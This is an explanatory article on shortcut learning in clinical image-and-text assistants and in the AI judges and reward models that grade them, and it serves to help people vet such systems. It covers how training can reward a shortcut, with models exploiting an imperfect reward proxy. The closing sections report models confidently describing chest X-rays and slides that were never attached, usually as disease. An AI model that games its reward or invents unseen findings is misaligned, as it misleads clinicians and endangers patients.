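# Shortcut learning in clinical image-and-text assistants and in the AI judges and reward models that score them

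## Clinical assistants, their judges and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers on the data at hand by relying on a signal that happens to accompany them, then fails on data where that link changes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under this name. In medicine, the signal may be a hospital's marker on an X-ray, the make of scanner or a tube in the patient's chest.

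Shortcut learning first drew attention in models that do one job, such as sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal. It now matters for two newer kinds of system, clinical assistants and AI judges, which can also pick up shortcuts because they learn from data. A clinical assistant is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and produces text. Clinicians use it to answer questions about medical images or to draft reports on them. An AI judge is a model that scores or accepts another model's output.

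### What makes a cue a shortcut

The assistant, hospitals and numbers in this example are invented. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out. The assistant reports a pneumothorax whenever a drain is visible on the X-ray, and at no other time. Chest drains also mislead real X-ray models, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work. Hospital A takes most of its X-rays on the wards, after treatment has begun. Hospital B takes them in the emergency department, before anyone has put in a drain.

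| Invented figures, 1,000 X-rays each | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a pneumothorax | 100 | 100 |
| of these, with a visible drain | 80 | 10 |
| X-rays without a pneumothorax | 900 | 900 |
| of these, with a visible drain | 20 | 45 |
| Correct answers from the assistant | 960 (96.0%) | 865 (86.5%) |

At hospital B the assistant does worse than a program that always answers "no pneumothorax", which would score 90%. At hospital A it scores 96%, but the 20 patients it misses are the ones without a drain, who have the most to gain from a report.

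Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give the definition a precise form. Let *Y* be the label (pneumothorax or not), *S* the cue (drain or not), *X* the whole image, and *X*\* the part of the image's content through which the disease itself shows, here the edge of the collapsed lung. In their setting, test data from a new hospital *t* follow

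$$P(X \mid X^*, S)\; P(X^* \mid Y)\; P(Y)\; P_t(S \mid Y).$$

Only the last factor changes from hospital to hospital. In the invented case, the chance of a drain given a pneumothorax falls from 0.80 to 0.10, while a collapsed lung looks the same in both places. The expected error of a model that relies on *X*\* alone is therefore the same everywhere in this family, while that of a model that relies on *S* varies. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners and in how common the disease is, so a drop in accuracy at a new site does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut.

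The drain fits this scheme except that a pneumothorax is the reason for it, whereas Makar and colleagues assume that neither the label nor the cue causes the other. The drain still has the defining property of a shortcut, because how often it accompanies the disease depends on when the hospital takes its X-rays.

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) separate cues by origin. Some correlations exist in the world, such as those between disease and treatment. Others come from how the data were assembled, for instance by taking sick patients from one hospital and healthy ones from another. They call a spurious correlation a "shortcut" only once a model uses it. Imaging papers often call the cue itself the shortcut, which is more convenient when the same cue may mislead two models. "Confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" mean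 much the same thing. The second is named after a horse that seemed to understand speech but was reading its questioners' faces.

A model may rely on the drain instead of the lung because training scores only whether the label is right, not how the model reached it. According to Steinmann and colleagues, models tend to learn the simpler signal and to rely on a cue when it is less noisy than the relevant feature. A drain is a bright tube several centimetres long, while the edge of a slightly collapsed lung can be a faint line that even radiologists miss.

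A test on more patients from hospital A cannot expose the problem, since the drain predicts the label there too. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Shape, position and the number of white pixels had all predicted the label equally well in the training pictures.

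### From an image and a question to an answer

A clinical assistant can fail in more ways than a network that outputs a single label. MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, is built in the usual way. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the model joins an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model, following the design of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3.

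Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 4,096 patches, and computes a list of numbers for each. Then, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes for Gemma 3, the system averages the lists of neighbouring patches until 256 remain and projects each into the format the language model uses for words. Each result, called a visual token, combines the patches from an area of 56 by 56 pixels. The system processes a CT scan slice by slice, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) allows up to 85 slices in a query, or 21,760 visual tokens.

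The language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and predicts the next piece of text, over and over. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, write the probability of a whole report *r* as

$$P(r \mid v, u) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t}),$$

where *v* stands for the visual tokens, *u* for the prompt and *r*<sub>&lt;t</sub> for everything the model has written so far. Each new word can thus draw on the image, on the wording of the question or on the model's own earlier words, and nothing in the formula obliges the image to matter.

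Srivastava and colleagues studied how a radiology model, LLaVA-Rad, divides its attention among these sources. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Across 100 chest X-rays, the weight on the image fell and the weight on the text rose as the report grew. They suspect that this is how one finding prompts another. Once the model has written that the heart is enlarged, fluid in the lungs becomes a likely next phrase whether or not the X-ray shows any. Attention weights are an indirect measure of what drives an answer, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It suggests two ways the invented assistant could rely on the drain. The model might go directly from the tube's pixels to "pneumothorax", or it might correctly write "chest drain in place" and then infer the diagnosis from that phrase.

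### What AI judges do

Marking free text by hand is slow, so hospitals and developers increasingly use another model to do it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models this way. Some judges score an output against a list of criteria, some choose between two candidates, some check an output against a reference and some attach a safety label. A judge of a clinical assistant does one of four jobs, whichever format it uses.

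An AI judge may grade answers on a benchmark, where a stored correct answer exists. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about medical images, gives a typical instruction: the judge must output O if the answer matches the correct one "or is a good enough answer to the question", and X otherwise. The second condition gives the judge a lot of discretion.

An AI judge may check draft reports before a radiologist signs them. No stored answer exists at that point, so the judge has to rely on the image, a checklist or the plausibility of the text.

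A judge may verify a model's answers as it produces them. In the common "best-of-n" arrangement, the assistant writes several answers and the judge picks one. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main uses of medical judges, alongside evaluation and training.

Judges also supply the reward in training, where their errors have the widest effect. A false acceptance, meaning a judge's approval of a wrong answer, inflates a score during grading and can put a wrong finding in front of a doctor during report checking. In training, it changes the assistant itself, which may then repeat the error for every later patient.

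Which mistakes a judge can catch depends on its inputs. A text-only judge reads the answer and any reference or checklist it is given, but not the image. If a correct reference says "no pneumothorax", the judge can easily catch the hypothetical assistant's mistake. Without a correct reference, it could miss the mistake because "chest drain in place, small residual pneumothorax" might also appear in a competent report.

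### How a score changes the assistant

After initial training on large collections of images and text, a model goes through a further stage of training that shapes how it answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this stage into imitating example answers, training on preferences, and training on verifiable rewards. The last two are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores and shifts towards those that scored well. MedGemma's developers used reinforcement learning for all the image-and-text training at this stage because they found it generalised better than imitation.

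Preference training needs a reward model, a model whose score serves as the training signal for another. People, or another AI system, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, set out the standard procedure. The reward model *R* gives each answer a number, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big),$$

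where *x* is the question, *y*<sup>+</sup> the preferred answer, *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model gives the human choice a probability of 73%. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the penalty is about four times as large. The pair carries no record of why someone preferred one answer, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the reward model can widen the gap by learning length, formatting or stock phrases. For a reward model that also receives the image, "mentions pneumothorax when a drain is visible" would do just as well.

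A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a stored correct one, so it needs no learned judge. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) gives a medical model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for malformed output. *OpenMedReason* (2026) awards one point for a properly marked reasoning passage, one for a properly marked answer and two if the answer is correct. "Verifiable" means that the answer can be checked against the stored one. The program doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound or the stored answer is right. Some developers go beyond matching answers. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) uses a reward model to score the written reasoning, and MedGemma 1.5's pathology training rewards overlap in wording with a reference text.

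Many of these projects use scores to update the model through group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to one question. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. Limits on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small.

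Take an X-ray from invented hospital A that shows both a drain and a pneumothorax, at a stage when the assistant still varies its answers. The stored answer is "yes". The assistant writes four responses:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, the edge of the lung is visible | 1 | +0.58 |
| Yes, a chest drain is in place | 1 | +0.58 |
| Yes, a chest drain is in place | 1 | +0.58 |
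| No | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The update strengthens each of the two responses based on the drain as much as the one based on the lung.

When a patient's lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in, the stored answer is "no". If one response in four says so, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the update strongly discourages the shortcut. If all four say "yes", they all receive a reward of 0, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. An assistant that always follows the drain therefore gets no correction from the X-rays on which the drain misleads it. Lambert's general caution applies here: a reward is at best a proxy for what the developers want, and with enough optimization, a model will exploit the difference.

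### Three faults that look alike from outside

Suppose an AI judge gives hospital A's assistant a score of 96%. At least three different situations could explain that score.

The assistant, the judge or both may use a shortcut. In the first case, the assistant infers a pneumothorax from the drain, while the judge is sound and compares each answer with a radiologist's careful reading. In the second, the assistant examines the lung and errs on one X-ray in ten, while the judge passes every right answer and also 60% of the wrong ones because their wording is polished. In the third, both rely on the drain. The judge receives the image, treats the drain as proof of a pneumothorax and accepts all of the assistant's answers except the 4% it rejects as unclear.

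| Invented figures | True accuracy, A | Judge's score, A | True accuracy, B | Judge's score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant uses a shortcut | 96.0% | 96.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Only the judge uses a shortcut | 90.0% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Both use the drain | 96.0% | 96.0% | 86.5% | 96.0% |

Moving the assistant to hospital B exposes its shortcut only if the judge is sound. If both rely on the drain, the score stays at 96% even though the assistant gets 135 X-rays wrong, because the judge approves about 130 of those answers. The two also need different remedies, since retraining an assistant that looks for tubes won't fix a judge that rewards polished answers, nor will replacing the judge fix the assistant.

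A judge and an assistant can easily acquire the same shortcut. They may have learned from the same X-rays or use the same image encoder, or the assistant may have trained on that judge's scores. Li and colleagues warn that judges can share failure modes with the models they grade and can favour output from related models. The countermeasures they list include hiding which model wrote an answer and pooling several judges. Those should reduce favouritism, but judges that all learned from hospital A's X-rays may all rely on the drain as a shortcut.

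A radiologist who relies on neither model can tell the cases apart by re-reading a sample of approved answers from hospital B. The false acceptances of the judge that favors polished answers would be scattered across all kinds of X-ray. Those of the judge that relies on drains would all be on X-rays showing either a drain with no pneumothorax or a pneumothorax with no drain.

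## Listing the misleading cues known from medical imaging

Someone vetting a clinical assistant first needs a list of cues that might mislead it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that take an image and return a probability for each possible label. The main studies date from 2018 to 2022, and their networks are now old, but hospitals still produce images with the same cues.

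Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The hospital and the machine

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also below 0.931 on each training hospital alone, at 0.805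 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The pooled score is so high because disease rates differ between the hospitals. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. In about 73% of pairs made up of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital, so the rule ties them, which counts as half a correct ranking. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86.

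A network can apply this rule because it can tell from an X-ray which hospital the image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would not have removed the cue.

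Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, by looking at the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images carried distinctive text and were stored in the hospital's archive with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built for a single hospital could use the same kind of shortcut.

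To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
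| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from elsewhere. The Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures have wide margins of error, but the pattern was the same whichever way the training data were skewed from balance.

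Early COVID-19 datasets often had this imbalance in its most extreme form, with every positive image from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only those Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

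They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which moved the prediction towards the label that each marker usually accompanied. This had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

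Some acquisition cues, such as contrast and sharpness, affect the whole image and depend on the machine and its settings. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied these two in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half and trained networks to spot the altered ones. Since no image showed disease, these "detectives" could learn only to detect the alterations. In COVIDx, a popular public collection, they separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. In three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.56.

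A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. A classifier trained on patients from one health system, with positive and negative cases from the same hospitals and months, had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on images from elsewhere. Choosing between them by their results on their own test images would have favored the first classifier, which did worse on images from elsewhere.

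### Treatment and the patient's path through the hospital

The chest drain in the invented example has a real counterpart. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained to find 14 conditions on NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. A drain was visible in 80% of them, the same share as at invented hospital A.

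The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected patients who no longer needed the diagnosis, since treated pneumothoraces are usually benign, while untreated ones can be life-threatening. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the drain, because doctors may have put drains into the larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

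The process of care can leave subtler traces in an image than the objects left by treatment. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Using only the pixels, their networks predicted all five patient characteristics and all 14 process variables they tested better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. A model given only the process variables, without the X-ray, predicted fracture better, with an AUC of 0.89.

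The order for an X-ray and the scanner used can predict a fracture because they reflect what staff already suspected. A doctor who thinks a hip is broken orders the X-ray as urgent and may send the patient to a different machine. Badgeley and colleagues tested how much of the network's performance came from these cues by keeping the same 207 test X-rays with a fracture and changing how they selected the comparison X-rays.

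| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, order priority and other process variables | 0.52 |

The network did no better than chance when everything was matched. An auditor who matched only on age and sex, a natural first step, would have found almost nothing.

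Badgeley and colleagues also repeated the test on a fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network had been trained on more fractures, and its input was a detailed crop of the hip joint instead of a shrunken image of the whole pelvis. The Australian data also included fewer characteristics to match on, so the test was easier to pass.

### Marks that people add

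Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without the ink and ran the pictures through a network approved as a medical device in Europe. This design isolates the ink's effect much better than comparing different patients would, because only the ink changes.

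| 107 harmless moles, 23 melanomas | False alarms | Melanomas found |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 22 |
| Ink beside the lesion | 58 | 23 |
| Ink cropped out of the picture | 3 | 23 |

The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because it measures how well a network ranks lesions against one another, and ink on every lesion raises all the scores together. A clinic using a fixed cut-off would have seen a much larger effect, with more than half of its harmless moles flagged as melanoma.

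Arrows are another such mark. Many of the COVID-19 images that DeGrave and colleagues used came from publications, where authors had added arrows and other annotations. Maps of the image regions that influenced the networks often highlighted these annotations.

### Patient groups

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider close to impossible. On data from other sources, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61, so these obvious explanations do not account for the result. One ninth of a chest X-ray usually worked about as well as the whole image, so covering up a single region would not remove the cue.

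These experiments show that the image contains the information, but not that a network asked about pneumonia uses it. That possibility matters because, as Gichoya and colleagues note, earlier research found that chest X-ray classifiers more often wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy.

The result may not extend to every kind of imaging. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions carried over poorly. The paper argues that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. The cue can also come from data other than images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital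 signs alone.

A treatment cue can also cause a difference in performance between patient groups. Networks that detect pneumothorax perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the two groups also differ in how often they have a chest drain. Once the researchers balanced how often drains appeared in each group, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. Retraining such a network on equal numbers of men and women could therefore leave its reliance on chest drains in place.

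### Telling a legitimate cue from a shortcut

For a classifier with only one task, it is possible to ban nearly every cue described so far. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives an AI auditor a checklist of spurious cues for pneumothorax, including drains, wires, electrodes, surgical clips, image borders, burned-in text and portable or lying-down positioning. The checklist works because the classifier always answers the same question.

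Whether a device in a medical image is a misleading cue depends on the question. If a nurse asks a clinical assistant whether the tip of a drain is in the right place, the drain is the finding, and the assistant needs to look at it to answer. In *MedQA-MM*, a study of exam-style questions about medical images, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore judge each cue question by question. They screened 1,347 candidate cases for devices or traces of treatment that might give the answer away, and confirmed only nine as shortcut risks and judged 48 more to be borderline.

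A cue is legitimate if the question asks about it. It is also legitimate if the people using the answer want the assistant to weigh it as evidence and the cue's link with the answer holds for the patients who depend on that answer. A model that relies on any other cue is using a shortcut.

To check the first condition, we can imagine that the cue disappears while everything else about the patient stays the same. If the correct answer changes, the question is about the cue. Removing the drain changes the answer to "Are there any tubes?" but not the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" Whether a question is about the cue can depend on how the label is worded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a collection of limb X-rays sorted into normal and abnormal, where metal hardware was one of the things that made an image abnormal, so detecting the hardware was part of the task.

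The second condition needs more judgement. Patients with drains usually do have a pneumothorax, and this may be just as true at another hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a model can exploit common medical practice, perform well at many sites and still be of little use. The link has to hold for the patients who need the diagnosis, who in this case are those without a drain.

A cue can also mislead when the reader of the answer already knows the same information. Older people break their hips more often, so age is real evidence of a fracture. But if a network infers the patient's age from the X-ray and the doctor, unaware of this, also adjusts for age, it is counted twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining their network's score with patient data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. They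 see no such problem in a system that works entirely on its own. It can arise when an assistant drafts a report for a radiologist, so the assistant should at least say which parts of the history it used.

Whether an earlier report is a misleading cue also depends on the question. An assistant needs the earlier findings to answer "Has the nodule grown since March?", but it can answer "What does today's X-ray show?" without them, and if it copies the old report, it will miss whatever has changed.

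### Which routes into assistants researchers have demonstrated

A cue can reach an assistant through the pixels, text burned into the image, the file's metadata, the clinical history or an earlier report. The classifier studies cover only the first two, so evidence for the other three has to come from newer work on models that handle both images and text.

The evidence that assistants use drains in the image as a cue is indirect. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Sourget and colleagues of six models related to CLIP, which learn to match images with the texts that describe them. All six did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. These models don't write answers, but assistants often contain an image encoder trained in this way.

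Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested ink as a cue by painting blue and purple dots on computer-generated pictures of skin. They then asked a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, whether the lesion was malignant. The dots raised the predicted probability of "malignant" on darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. A vendor's reassurance about one prompt may therefore not apply to another. On chest X-rays, their tool for finding influential cues ranked "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, among the top concepts that a model used to separate normal from abnormal. They did not edit any X-rays to confirm this.

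*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) is the broadest test of the other routes. Ten models, including MedGemma 1.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose one of 12 labels for each of 240 chest X-rays. The researchers then added a truthful or misleading piece of context and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

| Added context | Correct answers lost, truthful version | Correct answers lost, misleading version | Share of those misled that adopted the suggested label |
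|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

A misleading earlier X-ray, taken from another patient, did only slightly more damage than a genuine one, so most of that effect is probably instability in the model's answers. Misleading text had a larger effect, and the model usually switched to the label the text suggested. The arrows changed the model's answers but did not move them toward the suggested label. Lee and colleagues point out that this may be because the visual cues suggested the wrong label less clearly than the text did.

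The models were also poor at the basic task. From the image alone, they were right between 8.3% and 35.8% of the time, and guessing among 12 labels gives 8.3%. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a model could easily get wrong on a second try. The weakest model had only 20 correct answers that misleading text could change. In a small trial, warning GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts reduced the number of answers that misleading text changed. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the difference between true and false notes is too large for these problems to explain.

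This experiment shows that a false history or report can override the image. It does not show that training caused the models to favor text over images, or that they rely on text when it is true. The practical risk for a hospital is similar either way, since software may automatically attach an outdated report.

Marks on the image affect some models more than others. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 images in exam questions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points for three of the models, while others often mentioned the marks but lost little without them. Mentioning a cue therefore appears to be poor evidence that a model depends on it. They also found visible text in 5,645 of 13,940 images, but judged only 65 cases to be at high risk of revealing the answer, and did not measure the effect of removing that text. The influence of burned-in text on assistants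 can still only be inferred from results on classifiers.

Medical image files carry metadata in a header, which can list the scanner, the department and the patient's age. An image encoder receives only pixels, so the header can affect the model only if the hospital's software copies parts of it into the prompt. A model that follows a false note would probably also be influenced by a line reading "portable, intensive care", but none of these studies tested this.

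None of these studies tested an AI judge, so the ways misleading cues could reach one are also inferred. A judge that sees the image receives the same pixels as the assistant, including any misleading cues in them. A text-only judge can pick up cues from the history, an earlier report or the assistant's answer.

### The inventory

The table sorts the cues by origin. "Inferred" means that the evidence comes from classifiers or from reasoning about how assistants work.

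| Origin and cue | Evidence in classifiers | Possible routes | Evidence in image-and-text models | Legitimate, for example, when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquisition:** scanner, contrast, sharpness | Zech and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Pixels, metadata | Inferred | The question is about image quality |
| **Acquisition:** positioning, portable machine | DeGrave and colleagues, for positioning | Pixels, burned-in text, metadata | Inferred | The question is how the X-ray was taken |
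| **Treatment:** chest drain | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Pixels, history, earlier report | Better results with drains in six image-text encoders; inferred for assistants | The question is about the drain |
| **Treatment:** wires and leads | None described here | Pixels, history, earlier report | Flagged in one study, not confirmed by editing images | The question asks for devices |
| **Annotation:** ink on the skin | Winkler and colleagues | Pixels | Shown in one small open model | The question is which spot a doctor marked |
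| **Annotation:** arrows and circles | DeGrave and colleagues | Pixels | Shown, with effects that vary by model | The question is what the arrow points to |
| **Annotation:** side markers, hospital text | Zech and colleagues; DeGrave and colleagues | Pixels, burned-in text | Inferred | The question is which side is affected |
| **Patient group:** age, sex, race | Gichoya and colleagues, for race; availability only | Pixels, metadata, history | Inferred | Age affects the risk and the reader wants it included |
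| **Care process:** department, order priority | Badgeley and colleagues; Zech and colleagues | Pixels, metadata, history | Inferred | The tool works alone and its users have agreed to include it |
| **Care process:** reason for the X-ray, earlier report, draft note | Outside these studies | History, earlier report | Shown in ten models with false text | The text is accurate and the question calls for it |

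A published list will miss cues peculiar to one hospital, such as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai. The vetting team can look for more by checking whether disease prevalence differs across the values of each field the hospital records, such as scanner, department, time of day and order priority. Badgeley and colleagues found that 15 of their 19 patient and process variables were associated with fracture. Any field with a clear difference goes on the list as a candidate, and someone should then compare a few dozen images from each group side by side.

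## Checking whether the test can be passed without the image

The text of a benchmark can contain misleading cues, just as the images can. If the correct option is usually the longest, or the case history reveals the diagnosis, a model can do well on an image test without using the image. A vetting team should therefore find out how much of the benchmark score a model can get without the images before relying on an assistant's result.

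### Removing one input at a time

The basic check runs the model on each test item several times, changing only which parts of the item it receives. The full-input run includes the image, the question and the answer options. The text-only run leaves out the image, and the options-only run leaves out both the image and the question. Wang and colleagues did this for 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks and averaged the results over 13 configurations of open models. They also tested the models with the image and options but no question.

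| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Random guessing | about 22% |

The text-only score is 86% of the full score, but part of both is luck. A fairer measure subtracts the chance rate *c* from each:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{text}} - c}{A_{\text{full}} - c}.$$

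Here that gives (53.96 − 22.1) / (62.63 − 22.1), or 79%. For yes-or-no questions, *c* should be the score from always giving the more common answer, and that score can be well above 50%.

An options-only score above chance is the clearest sign of a faulty test. The options contain nothing about the individual patient, so any success must come from how they were written or from how common each disease is. A high text-only score is harder to interpret, because the question may contain a case history that a doctor would also use. It also doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. To test that, the team has to swap the image and see whether the answer changes.

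### Leaving the image out without saying so

The wording of the text-only prompt affects accuracy. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the same questions in two ways. In "mirage mode" they sent the usual prompt, which still referred to an image, but attached none. In "guess mode" they added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On the general-knowledge benchmark, MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects and lower in five.

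Asadi and colleagues propose that a model told the image is missing reasons cautiously from the facts in the question, while a model given no warning treats the question like any other on a benchmark. In their account, the unwarned model describes a plausible image and answers from that description, using patterns it has learned about the usual answers to such questions. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. However, they did not examine the model's internal workings, and the guess prompt also asked for a written reason, so the warning was not the only difference between the two prompts.

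Many benchmark designers look for leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This can miss questions that the model would get right if the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A vetting team should instead remove the image without saying so and keep the rest of the prompt the same. It should also count refusals separately, since a model that declines to answer gets a low score even on a leaky test.

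Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to frontier models without the images. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a normal report with separate findings and conclusions. When asked to name the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate of such descriptions to 90–100% for most models.

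GPT-5, acting as an AI judge, counted the responses that made any mention of a missing image or of uncertainty. The exact rates may be off, because *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that both of its own judges overestimated how often models did this, compared with human labels. But the examples are still reason enough to send a clinical assistant a few requests with no image attached, because a failed upload in a hospital would also leave it without an image.

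The invented findings also tend to be diseases. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image, 200 times each, with a line in the prompt falsely stating that there was one attachment. Overall, the model reported disease much more often than normal results, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent action.

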